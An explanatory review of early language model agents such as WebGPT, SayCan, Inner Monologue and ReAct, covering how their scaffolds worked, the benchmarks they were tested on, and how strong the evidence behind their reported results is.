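# Early language model agents, 2022 to 2023: what ReAct, Toolformer, AutoGPT and similar systems showed about tool use and planning

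## What these agents are and how they were tested

A language model agent is a large language model running in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result as text, and chooses again until it stops or someone stops it. These agents first appeared between the end of 2021 and the end of 2023, when researchers, and soon hobbyists, connected language models, which until then had only written text, to search engines, calculators, simulated shops and real robots. Their builders claimed that language models could use tools and plan. The evidence for these claims varies in quality, and much of it comes from a handful of tests.

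### How text becomes action

A language model predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text a user gives it is called the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that users could give GPT-3, OpenAI's model of that year, a new task through the prompt alone. To get a French translation, for example, a user can write a few English phrases with their French equivalents, then add the English phrase to be translated. The most likely continuation is the French for that last phrase. Each solved pair is a worked example, which papers call an exemplar or few-shot example. Worked examples leave the model itself unchanged, whereas fine-tuning changes it through further training on chosen data, typically thousands of labelled examples or more for each task.

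Worked examples take up space in the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The window also has to hold the agent's instructions and the record of everything it has done so far. GPT-3's context window was 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,400 words.

A language model only writes text, so an agent also needs an ordinary program around the model to turn that text into actions. This program is called the scaffold or, in newer writing, the harness. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent simply as a language model plus a harness. The scaffold builds the prompt and scans the model's output for tool calls, which are pieces of text in an agreed form, such as the word "search" followed by a query in brackets. It executes each call and puts the result, called the observation, into the next prompt.

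One sample task from the text game ALFWorld, given in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026), is to put a pillow in an armchair. The opening observation places the agent in the middle of a room and lists the furniture, including an armchair and a coffee table. Given the goal, this list and the permitted commands, the model might output "go to coffeetable 1". The game carries out the command and returns a list of what is on the table. If the list includes a pillow, the sensible next actions are to take it, go to the armchair and put it down there. If not, the model has to choose another place to look, and the record of the wasted trip stays in the prompt, where it can influence later choices.

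Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) describe the same loop formally in *ReAct*. At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), a rule that gives each possible action a probability based on the context. The context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) is the whole history so far. In these agents the language model serves as the policy, so cₜ, which gets longer with every step, can outgrow the model's fixed context window.

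### What the models lacked

Arithmetic was the clearest weakness. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 2,000 random problems of each type, with worked examples in the prompt. It solved every two-digit addition and 80% of three-digit ones, but only about a quarter of four-digit additions and subtractions and 29% of two-digit multiplications. A search of its training text found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions, and many of its wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, so it was not just reciting sums it had seen. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) attributes part of the problem to how models split long numbers into unpredictable fragments.

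Language models solved more maths word problems when they wrote out their reasoning, but they still made arithmetic errors. This written reasoning is called a chain of thought, and a model usually produces it before its answer because the worked examples in the prompt do the same. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave eight such examples to PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and set a new record on GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems. *PAL* (2022) replaced numbers in the GSM8K problems with larger ones and examined 25 of the resulting failures. In 16 of them, the model's reasoning was nearly identical to its reasoning for the original problem, so the error was in the calculation rather than the method. This is a strong argument for giving the model a calculator.

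Language models also had weaknesses unrelated to calculation. *Toolformer* (2023), which describes a model trained to call tools, lists ignorance of recent events, a tendency to invent facts and no awareness of the passage of time, and argues that larger models would only partly fix these problems. A model without a scaffold also could not act in the world. It could describe how to book a flight but could not book one.

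### Tool use and planning

Using a tool requires a model to make several decisions. Lilian Weng's overview *LLM Powered Autonomous Agents* (2023) lists those in API-Bank, a test built on 53 tools: whether the request needs a tool, which tool to call and with what input, and whether the result is good enough or the model should change the input and call again. A model can fail at any of these even when the tool works. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) proposed a design in which a language model passes questions on to specialist modules. Weng reports that in the paper's calculator experiments, a model with seven billion parameters did worse on arithmetic problems stated in words than on those stated in figures, because it could not reliably extract the right numbers from the sentence.

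Planning means choosing a sequence of steps toward a goal and revising it when a step fails. An agent may be competent at using tools but hopeless at planning. Yao and colleagues show an ALFWorld run in which an agent keeps issuing commands as though there were a pepper shaker in an empty sink. The commands are well formed, but the agent never changes its plan. Most published results are success rates, the share of test tasks that an agent completes in full, and a success rate alone does not distinguish bad tool calls from bad plans.

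### WebGPT, the forerunner

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which OpenAI published that December, gave GPT-3 a text-only browser with ten commands for searching Bing, following links, finding phrases on a page, scrolling, saving quotations as references, and stopping to write its answer. Any other output counted as an invalid action and used up a step. Because the context window was limited, the scaffold started afresh at each step, showing the model only a written summary of the question and the current state of the browser.

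Nakano and colleagues assumed that a pre-trained model could not operate this browser because it would not know the format of the commands. They recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. They then collected about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of the model's answers and trained a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model ranked highest.

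Human judges preferred these answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on the Reddit forum that supplied the questions 69% of the time. The 56% figure is the better evidence, as Nakano and colleagues argue, because both sides in that comparison cited references and wrote in a similar style. Neither figure measures accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, which was better than plain GPT-3 but worse than people. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the model still made basic errors, and that citations could make those errors seem authoritative.

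All this took a lot of human labour, and the systems of 2022 were mostly designed to do without it. Ten months later, ReAct got PaLM to use three simpler Wikipedia commands with at most six worked examples in the prompt.

### Four recurring tests

ReAct's experiments used four existing tests, and later systems took several of them up again.

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) is a set of about 113,000 questions meant to require two or more Wikipedia passages. Crowd workers read pairs of paragraphs and were asked to write questions that drew on both. One question asks which band a member of the rock group Mother Love Bone had belonged to earlier, and describes him only as the member who died shortly before the group's album "Apple" came out. The article on Mother Love Bone identifies him as the singer, Andrew Wood, and an article on another album connects Wood with the answer, Malfunkshun.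 The usual score is exact match, so a correct answer in different words can count as wrong. Much of the difficulty lies in finding the passages. Yang and colleagues' system scored 45% when it received the right two paragraphs among eight irrelevant ones, and 25% when it had to search Wikipedia for them, as agents do. In a hand check of 100 questions, about 6% needed only one passage and 2% had no answer. Researchers still use the test; *KGCaRe* (2026) reports results on 500 of its questions.

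In the FEVER benchmark, a system must label a claim as supported, refuted, or not enough information. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, had annotators write 185,445 claims by extracting and altering statements from Wikipedia. A typical harder claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. Checking it takes one article to place the riots in Los Angeles County and another to establish that county's rank. Only about 12% of claims draw on more than one page, so FEVER tests lookup far more than planning. The original rules also required the correct evidence for a supported or refuted verdict. The first system scored 32% under those rules and 51% on the verdict alone. ReAct's experiments counted only the verdict, which random guessing gets right about 33% of the time.

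In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores by typing commands. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built it as a text counterpart to a visual simulator of homes. The six types of task are putting an object somewhere, doing so after cleaning it, after heating it or after cooling it, putting away two objects, and examining an object under a lamp. Papers usually quote the success rate on 134 unseen games, which are set in rooms that do not occur in the training games. When a command fails, the game displays "Nothing happens" without explaining why. The agent succeeds only if it completes the whole task, so it fails if it leaves a cold potato on the counter when the goal was a hot one.

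The text version of ALFWorld is much easier than the visual simulator. Shridhar and colleagues' trained agent completed 35% of the unseen games in text, but only 10% of the unseen tasks when it had to interpret the simulator's camera images and carry out the movements, and 3% when people had phrased the goals in their own words instead of the standard templates. A high ALFWorld score is therefore evidence of how well an agent chooses steps, but little evidence of how well it would control a robot. Researchers still use ALFWorld too, as in the 2026 paper with the pillow task.

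WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products from Amazon. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, collected 12,087 written requests, and held back 500 for testing. The agent searches, opens product pages, selects options such as size or colour, and buys one item. A formula then grades the purchase:

reward = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within the limit) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

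One request is for black-and-blue sneakers, good in the rain, with puffy soles, for under 90 dollars. It specifies two attributes, one option and a price, so an agent that buys the right shoe in the wrong colour gets a reward of (2 + 0 + 1) ÷ 4, or 0.75. The task score is the average reward times 100. The success rate counts only purchases with a reward of exactly 1, so the score can be much higher than the success rate. WebShop's baseline, a simple method used for comparison, pasted the request into the search box and bought the first result. It scored 45.6 and succeeded 9.6% of the time. The best trained agents scored around 60 and succeeded 29% of the time, compared with success rates of 50% for average people and 59.6% for the most skilled.

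Yao and colleagues also examined why WebShop agents failed. They kept the baseline's crude search but let a program with access to the hidden grading choose the best product and options from the results. Success rose from 9.6% to 85.4%, so the search was mostly good enough and the agents failed mainly at choosing what to buy.

### The systems in order

The dates are those of first publication or release.

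- December 2021: WebGPT answers questions with a text browser.
- January 2022: *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* prompts models to turn household goals into lists of steps.
- April 2022: SayCan lets a language model choose among a robot's skills.
- May 2022: MRKL routes questions to calculators, databases and other modules.
- May 2022: TALM fine-tunes a model to call tools.
- July 2022: Inner Monologue feeds reports of what happened back to a robot's language model.
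- October 2022: ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions.
- November 2022: PAL has the model write a program and leaves the calculation to Python.
- February 2023: Toolformer learns tool calls from examples that the model generates itself.
- March 2023: Reflexion retries failed tasks with written notes on what went wrong.
- March 2023: HuggingGPT hands parts of a request to specialist models.
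- March and April 2023: AutoGPT and BabyAGI, both open source, pursue goals that users type in.
- April 2023: Generative Agents gives the characters in a simulated town a memory.
- April 2023: ChemCrow, and a separate system by Boiko and colleagues, apply language models to chemistry.
- April 2023: LLM+P translates planning problems for a conventional planning program.
- May 2023: Voyager plays Minecraft and stores the code for skills it has worked out.
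- July to November 2023: WebArena, AgentBench and GAIA test many models on common sets of tasks.

### Kinds of evidence

The evidence for these systems is of very different kinds. A robot trial shows that a complete system, including gripper and camera, did something physical, but trials are slow and few, and a dropped can may result from a problem with the gripper rather than the language model. Comparisons of prompts can be run hundreds of times, and they allow an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. For ReAct, Yao and colleagues wrote one set of worked examples and then deleted the reasoning, the actions, or both. Since all else stayed the same, a difference in score can be attributed to the deleted part, at least for that model and those examples. Training experiments can similarly test what fine-tuning adds, although success with a calculator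 and a calendar does not show whether the model could use an unfamiliar tool.

A demonstration shows that something happened at least once, but not how often, and its value as evidence depends heavily on who judged the result. Weng notes that a language model rated ChemCrow's answers to chemistry problems nearly equal to those of GPT-4 working alone, while human experts rated ChemCrow's far higher. Experiments with repeated attempts do give success rates, but some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts themselves, or from a signal that the last attempt failed, which an agent outside the laboratory might not get. For formal planning problems, a program can check every step of a plan, so the score does not depend on anyone's opinion, but the problems are artificial.

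Open-source releases such as AutoGPT came with almost no measurements. Their popularity is evidence of what people wanted, and users' reports are a fair guide to how the programs failed, but not to how often. Independent benchmarks are the best evidence of which system is better, because people with no stake in a particular agent set the tasks and score every agent the same way. Most of these benchmarks appeared in the second half of 2023, after the boldest claims had been made.

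## Robot trials: SayCan and Inner Monologue

A robot can follow a plan only if it knows how to perform every step and the room allows it. A language model trained on text has no information about the robot's skills or the room. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues measured the resulting problem in a simulator in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (January 2022), and Google's robotics researchers began working on it with real robots a few months later.

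### Plans that could not be executed

Huang and colleagues asked language models to list the steps for 88 household tasks, such as getting a glass of milk. The models had not been trained for this. The prompt included one worked example, although the paper's title uses the term "zero-shot".

Ten people then judged whether each plan would complete its task. On average, they approved 78% of the plans from the largest GPT-3 model and 70% of the plans that people had written for the same tasks. This comparison favors GPT-3 because the model could write anything, while the people had to build their plans from a fixed set of actions.

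Only 8% of GPT-3's plans ran in the simulator, VirtualHome, which accepts 42 basic actions combined with the names of objects it recognises. "I first walk to the bedroom" has the wrong form. "Microwave the chocolate milk" uses a verb and an object that VirtualHome lacks. "Open TV" should be "switch on TV". A plan also fails if it omits a step that people take for granted, such as opening the fridge before taking out the milk.

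The remedy was to translate each step into the nearest permitted one. Huang and colleagues listed all 47,522 permitted steps and used a second, much smaller language model to convert each into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning. At every step the planning model proposed several phrases. The scaffold converted these into vectors too, and scored each pairing of a proposed phrase with a permitted step:

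score = similarity of the two vectors + β × average log probability of the proposed phrase

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and β sets how much the planning model's own confidence counts. The scaffold added the permitted step with the highest score to both the plan and the prompt, so the model wrote its next step as a continuation of permitted ones. The scaffold also chose a worked example similar to the new task, such as shaving when the task was to apply lotion.

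The share of executable plans rose from 8% to 73% for GPT-3, and from 18% to 79% for Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code. Correctness, as rated by the human judges, fell from 78% to 66% for GPT-3 and from 65% to 55% for Codex. Each correctness figure has a standard error of five to eight points, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Some of the drop came from translation, because steps such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste" match no single permitted step. In other cases the scaffold found nothing similar enough and ended the plan early, partly because VirtualHome lacks actions that some tasks need.

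Executability means little by itself, since the older and smaller GPT-2 reached 39% mostly by copying the worked example regardless of the task. None of the models received any information about the room, and they planned for a simulated body that never made mistakes handling objects.

### How SayCan chooses an action

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues addressed both problems with SayCan, which they first described in April 2022 in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*. SayCan controls a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen. The robot has a fixed list of skills, each with its own control software and a short description such as "pick up the apple". The language model, PaLM in the main trials, only scores the descriptions on this list, so it cannot propose a step that the robot has no skill for.

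Each step of a task goes as follows:

1. The scaffold gives the language model the instruction, 17 worked examples and the steps taken so far. For every skill, the model supplies the probability that the skill's description comes next.
2. For every skill, a value function estimates how likely the skill is to succeed if the robot tries it now.
3. The scaffold multiplies the two numbers, and the robot carries out the skill with the highest product.
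4. The scaffold adds that skill's description to the prompt and repeats the process, until the highest-scoring option is "done".

In symbols, the robot chooses the skill π that maximises

p(ℓ | i) × p(c | s, ℓ)

where ℓ is the skill's description, i the instruction, s the current state of the robot and its surroundings, and c the event that the skill succeeds. Multiplying makes sense if a failed skill contributes nothing and a successful one helps with the probability that the language model assigned to it, which is what Ahn and colleagues assume.

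The value function comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase its reward. Here the reward was 1 if the skill succeeded and 0 if it failed, so the expected reward equals the probability of success.

Suppose someone asks for an apple while the robot is at the table and the apple is on a counter, out of sight. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

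| Skill | Language model's score | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the apple | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Find an apple | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Put down the apple | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The language model rates "pick up the apple" twice as highly as "find an apple", but the robot cannot pick up an apple that is not there, so it selects "find an apple". Once the robot reaches the counter and sees the apple, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.85, and the robot would select that skill next.

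In the trials, the second score was often cruder than this description suggests. Only picking up objects used a learned value function, and Ahn and colleagues adjusted its output by hand, treating raw values of 0.2 or less as impossible and 0.5 or more as certain. They fixed the score for putting something down at 1 and relied on the language model not to suggest it too early. They also gave the robot the location of every object in advance, so "find an apple" meant driving to known coordinates, and the trials did not test whether the robot could search a kitchen.

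### Results in the kitchen

Ahn and colleagues tested 101 instructions, ranging from letting go of a can to fetching a drink and a snack for someone who had just exercised. For each attempt, three people judged whether the chosen skills were right for the instruction and, from video, whether the robot had done what was asked. On each question, two yes votes out of three counted as success.

In a mock kitchen, where the robot's skills had been trained, SayCan planned correctly for 84% of the instructions and carried out 74%. In a real office kitchen, it planned correctly for 81% and carried out 60%. Planning was almost as accurate in the real kitchen, but the robot failed to carry out roughly one correct plan in four, compared with one in eight in the mock kitchen. Long tasks were harder. SayCan planned 11 of the 15 long tasks in the mock kitchen correctly and completed seven.

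Without the value function, planning success in the mock kitchen fell from 84% to 67%. The drop was largest on 11 instructions that tested whether SayCan accounted for the robot's situation, for example by starting the robot with a can already in its gripper. SayCan planned seven of these correctly with the value function and two without it. When PaLM instead wrote steps freely and the scaffold matched them to the nearest skill, much as Huang and colleagues had done in VirtualHome, overall planning success was 74%.

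This grounding in what the robot can do halved overall planning errors, from 33% to 16%. That is a substantial gain, but it does not support the claim Ahn and colleagues make in their introduction that grounding "nearly doubles" performance. They report only planning results for the two reduced versions, so how much the value function improved the robot's physical performance is unknown.

The choice of language model mattered about as much. When FLAN, an earlier Google model with 137 billion parameters, replaced PaLM, SayCan planned 70% of the instructions correctly and carried out 61%. When the whole instruction went directly to the robot's control software, without a language model, the robot completed none.

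About two thirds of SayCan's planning errors came from the language model and the rest from the value function. PaLM tended to stop long tasks too soon, for example after delivering one of two objects, and it had trouble with negation, as in a request for a snack other than an apple. Asking PaLM to write an explanation before scoring the skills helped with negation in a few examples, but Ahn and colleagues give no success rate.

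Carrying out plans proved harder than making them, most clearly when the researchers added skills for using a drawer. SayCan planned all 21 requests correctly but completed only a third of them, because the robot often failed to open the drawer wide enough or close it completely. It never managed to put away both a Coke and a Pepsi. Planning had needed 17 worked examples, while the control software had needed 68,000 demonstrations, which people recorded over 11 months by steering ten robots remotely.

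### Feeding the results back

SayCan adds a skill's description to the prompt whether or not the skill worked. If the gripper closes on air, the prompt still lists the can as picked up, and the robot may go on to the delivery step without it. The value function offers some protection because it is computed from the current state before each step, but Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that SayCan does not easily react when a high-scoring skill fails.

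*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, July 2022) added the observations that SayCan's language model lacked. After a skill ends, the scaffold can insert into the model's prompt a note that the skill failed or a list of the objects in view, and the model then chooses the next step. In one worked example, a person asks the robot to move a drink from the table to the counter. The robot tries to pick up a water, but the list shows only tea, grapefruit soda and crisps, so it takes the soda. Its first attempt to put the soda down fails, and it tries again. Despite the name, the monologue is mostly outside feedback rather than the model's own reasoning. Yao and colleagues later tested the effect of this difference by comparing ReAct with a prompt in this style.

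Huang and colleagues compared SayCan with two versions of Inner Monologue over 120 trials in a kitchen. In some trials, people deliberately made the robot's skills fail. SayCan succeeded 30.8% of the time, far below its earlier 74%, because the tasks were different and included these deliberate failures. The version of Inner Monologue that received reports of success or failure succeeded 48.7% of the time, and the version that also received the list of objects succeeded 60.4% of the time. When people made skills fail, SayCan completed none of the drawer tasks, while both versions of Inner Monologue completed 44.4%. When they didn't, the full version still did better than SayCan on all three groups of tasks, for example 75% against 50% on simple pick-up requests.

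The trials behind these gains used only eight instructions, so the percentages for particular kinds of task rest on few attempts. A trained image model judged whether each skill had worked, but a person typed in the list of visible objects, so the 60.4% result relied on a human to identify what the robot could see. In a check on ten kitchen episodes, the more accurate of two automatic object detectors missed 28% of the objects.

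A second experiment used a robot arm at a table and no human help. The arm had to finish a stack of three blocks or sort toy fruit and bottles onto separate plates, and the researchers added random errors to its movements. With a list of objects made only at the start, the arm succeeded in 20% of trials. The success rate was 45% with a list updated after every step, 40% with only reports of success or failure, and 90% with both the updates and the reports.

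The stacking task shows the reason for the jump. One block was hidden at first, so the planner needed an updated list of objects to include it, and the added errors meant it also needed a signal to retry failed steps. The tasks were close to ideal for showing the value of feedback, and each figure comes from only 20 trials. The planner was a version of GPT-3 with just 1.3 billion parameters, which suggests that the planning itself was easy.

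Even with feedback, the best version of Inner Monologue stacked all the blocks in only 26% of trials in a simulated version of the table, where the scaffold could read the exact position of every block. Huang and colleagues also saw language models ignore the feedback and choose skills involving objects that were not there.

Inner Monologue also reports more surprising behaviour. When the robot failed to lift a block and a person explained that it was too heavy, the model proposed finding a lighter one, although no worked example had shown this. The paper describes such behaviour as inconsistent and gives no success rates for it.

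### The limits of a fixed skill list

Physical trials are good evidence that checking what the robot can currently do improves a language model's choice of steps, and that reports of failure let the model recover. These are fairly narrow claims, and a text game could test the logic of both, but it would include half-open drawers and hidden blocks only if someone had programmed them in.

The trials are much weaker evidence that language models could plan for robots in general. SayCan's kitchen had 15 kinds of object and five known locations, and every plan was a sequence of skills that engineers had already built and judged reliable enough to include. When asked to wipe the table, the robot could only bring a sponge. Both teams identify these skills as the bottleneck, which a better language model would not have removed.

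In 2026 Google's robots still divide the work between a planner and a controller, but the controller is now a model that turns camera images and written instructions directly into movement. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the latest such model in November. The planner, described in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), calls these models as tools, follows their progress on video and can retry failed steps. Long household tasks remain difficult even in simulation, where *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues, 2026) found that the best of three planning methods, an adaptation of ReAct, succeeded 45.3% of the time.

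## Controlled comparison of prompts: ReAct

Inner Monologue showed that a robot's planner does better when it is told what its last action did. It left open whether a model also benefits from writing down its own reasoning between actions. Yao and colleagues, at Princeton University and Google, tested this in October 2022 without robots, by changing only the prompt. They called their method ReAct, short for reasoning and acting.

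### A thought as an action

At each step an ordinary agent picks an action from A, the set of commands that its environment accepts, such as "go to fridge 1". ReAct enlarges the set:

Â = A ∪ L

L is the space of language, meaning any text at all. When the agent picks something from L, the result is a thought. A thought leaves the environment unchanged and produces no observation. Its only effect is on the context, to which the scaffold appends it:

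cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

Here âₜ is the thought, and appending it to the context affects which action the model generates next. Once the context contains a sentence about needing to wash the knife in the sink, the model is more likely to generate a command to go to the sink.

An agent trained from scratch would struggle to learn which thoughts are useful, because there are infinitely many to choose from. ReAct avoids this problem by using PaLM, a model that already writes sensible English, without training it further. Worked examples show the model what kinds of thoughts to write. People created these examples by solving a few tasks themselves and typing their thoughts between their actions.

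The question-answering examples include a thought before every action. Household tasks can take more than 50 actions, so their examples include thoughts only at turning points, and the model decides when to write one. Each thought in the household prompts is written as a command beginning with "think:", and the reply is always "OK."

### One question, step by step

For HotpotQA and FEVER, the agent has three commands. Search returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with a given name or, if no such page exists, five similar names. Lookup returns the next sentence on the page that contains a given phrase, like the "find" function in a browser. Finish submits an answer. Much better search programs existed, but Yao and colleagues wanted to make the model reason about what to look for.

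In one of the six worked examples for HotpotQA, the question is about the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. The Colorado orogeny was an ancient episode of mountain building.

| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Find the orogeny, then the area, then the area's elevation | Search[Colorado orogeny] | It was an episode of mountain building in and around Colorado |
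| This text does not mention the eastern sector | Lookup[eastern sector] | The eastern sector extends into the High Plains |
| Now find the elevation of the High Plains | Search[High Plains] | The name refers to two different regions |
| Search for the American one instead | Search[High Plains (United States)] | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
| That answers the question | Finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft] | |

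The thoughts in this trace break the question into parts, identify an unhelpful observation, and reword a failed search. Because a person wrote the trace as an example for the model to imitate, it isn't evidence of what the model could do.

The model's answer to a FEVER claim that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010 varied with the prompt. With ReAct, it searched for the title, wrote that the film dated from 2007, and rejected the claim. When the worked examples in the prompt contained no thoughts, it ran the same search but accepted the claim. When they contained reasoning but no searches, it wrote that the film was made in 2010 and accepted the claim.

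### Making the baselines

All the methods use the same randomly chosen tasks as worked examples, six for HotpotQA and three for FEVER. Removing the thoughts from the ReAct prompt leaves actions and observations. Removing the actions and observations leaves a chain of thought. Removing all three leaves just questions and answers, which Yao and colleagues call standard prompting.

Removing the thoughts to make the actions-only prompt left the remaining text unchanged. The chain-of-thought examples needed some rewriting, because a thought about what to search for makes no sense without a search. In the Colorado example, the rewritten reasoning states that the eastern sector extends into the High Plains and gives the elevation, as if from memory. A model that imitates this reasoning also imitates its confident recall, which may encourage it to invent facts. The gap between ReAct and chain of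 thought therefore reflects more than access to Wikipedia.

Yao and colleagues also tested self-consistency, a stronger version of chain of thought. The model writes 21 chains for each question, with some randomness in word choice, and the scaffold takes the most common answer. They combined this vote with ReAct in two ways. In one, the agent tries ReAct first and falls back on the vote if it has no answer after seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER. In the other, the vote comes first, and ReAct takes over when the most common answer appears in fewer than half the chains, a sign that the model lacks the knowledge to answer reliably.

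### Results on questions and claims

The HotpotQA figures are exact matches and the FEVER figures are correct verdicts, both in per cent.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain of thought, vote of 21 | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Vote first, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| ReAct first, then vote | 35.1 | 62.0 |
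| Best systems trained for the task | 67.5 | 89.5 |

On HotpotQA, access to Wikipedia made the results slightly worse. ReAct scored below chain of thought and even below standard prompting, in which the model answers directly, without tools or reasoning. Its score of 27.4% was respectable for a prompt with six worked examples, and close to the 25% of the system that Yang and colleagues had trained in 2018. However, trained systems had since reached 67.5%.

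ReAct did better on FEVER, beating chain of thought by 4.6 points. Yao and colleagues suggest that looking things up helps more here because a true claim and a false one may differ in a single detail. Even so, the vote of 21 chains, which used no lookups, scored within half a point of ReAct.

Adding thoughts to the actions-only prompt raised the score by 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 2.0 on FEVER. Yao and colleagues give no margins of error. On a random sample of 500 HotpotQA questions, ReAct scored 29.4%, two points above its main result and equal to the chain-of-thought score, so gaps of this size deserve little weight.

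The combinations gave the strongest results on these two tests. They beat the vote alone by up to 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 4.2 on FEVER, and matched the 21-chain vote with only three to five chains. These results would be hard to explain unless the model's memory and Wikipedia failed on different questions. Reaching the step limit is also a good signal to switch methods, because agents that ran that long had nearly always gone wrong. Only 0.84% of ReAct's correct HotpotQA runs took seven steps.

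### Why the runs failed

Yao and colleagues labelled 200 HotpotQA runs by hand to find out how ReAct and chain of thought differed. The sample had 50 correct and 50 incorrect runs from each method.

| Label | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| *Share of correct answers* | | |
| Sound reasoning and facts | 94% | 86% |
| Invented reasoning or facts | 6% | 14% |
| *Share of incorrect answers* | | |
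| Faulty reasoning | 47% | 16% |
| Empty or unhelpful search | 23% | does not apply |
| Invented reasoning or facts | 0% | 56% |
| Right answer in different words | 29% | 28% |

Invented facts were the main failure of chain of thought. Asked when a journal from an organisation in the Bronx first appeared, the model answered 1916 with no support, but the correct year was 1909. ReAct almost eliminated these errors and replaced them with others. Its 0% rate of invented facts covers only wrong answers, though, and some of its correct answers were lucky. Asked which of the board games San Marco and About Time came out first, it found a district of Venice and a 2013 film instead of the games, concluded from these that San Marco was older, and was marked correct.

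Nearly half of ReAct's failures were due to faulty reasoning, which includes cases where the model got stuck repeating the same thought and command. Yao and colleagues suspect that their decoding method caused these loops, since it always takes the most probable next token and so gives the model little chance of breaking a pattern. ReAct has no way to restart a task after such a loop, an ability that Reflexion later added. Other runs failed because of poor strategy. For example, one question listed nine cast members of *Hairspray* and asked about the actress who appeared alongside them, and the agent started looking up the nine one by one.

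Unhelpful searches caused another 23% of the failures. The search command needed nearly the exact name of a page, and after a bad result the model often failed to recover. A better search tool might have prevented many of these failures, so ReAct's low HotpotQA score is partly a result of using a deliberately weak one.

More than a quarter of the answers marked wrong were correct but did not match the official answer. In one case, the chain-of-thought prompt produced "Psych", the name of a television series, but the official answer was a sentence describing the series. In another, a hotel had grown since the benchmark's creators wrote their question about its size. Only ReAct found the current figure, which did not match the outdated official answer.

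The labels allow a rough correction of the scores. Removing correct answers that relied on made-up information and adding right answers worded differently from the reference gives ReAct about 47% and chain of thought 45%. With about 50 runs behind each percentage, that difference is too small to separate the methods. The correction still suggests that exact match understates both methods' accuracy and that ReAct's apparent deficit on HotpotQA is not real.

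### Fine-tuning on successful runs

A few worked examples in a prompt might be a poor way to teach a model to search, so Yao and colleagues also tried fine-tuning. They trained two smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, on 3,000 runs in which ReAct had reached the correct answer. They did the same with runs from each of the other three prompt formats.

These smaller models did worse with ReAct than with any of the other three formats when prompted with worked examples, but they did best with ReAct after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the full PaLM.

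Fine-tuning on actions alone also worked much better than fine-tuning on plain answers or chains of thought, which soon made the models worse. Yao and colleagues argue that training on answers or chains of thought makes a model memorise facts, some of them invented, that do not help with the next question, whereas training on runs with searches teaches it how to find the facts it needs. The experiment covers only HotpotQA, but it is better evidence for tool use than the prompting results, and it pointed toward training models to call tools instead of describing the tools in a prompt.

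### Household tasks

The effect of thoughts was much larger in ALFWorld, the text game of household chores. In one game the agent has to put a clean knife on a countertop. With ReAct, PaLM began with two thoughts, in which it planned to find a knife, clean it in the sink and put it on a countertop, and listed the places where a knife was likely to be. Then it issued 11 commands without another thought, going through the cabinets, drawers and countertops in order until it saw a knife. It wrote one more thought after finding the knife, another after picking it up and a third after washing it, each naming the next step. The run took five thoughts and 16 commands.

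The search succeeded because a knife happened to be in plain sight. The agent walked past six closed cabinets and drawers without opening any of them.

With an actions-only prompt, PaLM found the same knife after two commands. It then tried to clean the knife at a countertop instead of the sink, and nothing happened. The agent never went to the sink. It circled the same three countertops, trying to clean one knife and pick up others, and every attempt failed. The context recorded that the agent had picked up the knife, but no thought stated that the next step was to go to the sink. In this example, ReAct's thoughts kept track of the agent's progress and next step but did not help it search.

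Yao and colleagues ran ReAct on the 134 unseen games with six prompts for each type of task, each containing two of three worked examples in a particular order. The best set of prompts completed 71% of the games, the worst 48%, and the average was 57%. The best actions-only set completed 45%, less than the worst ReAct set. Yao and colleagues don't give an actions-only average, but they report that thoughts raised the success rate by an average of 62% in relative terms, which implies an actions-only average of about 35%.

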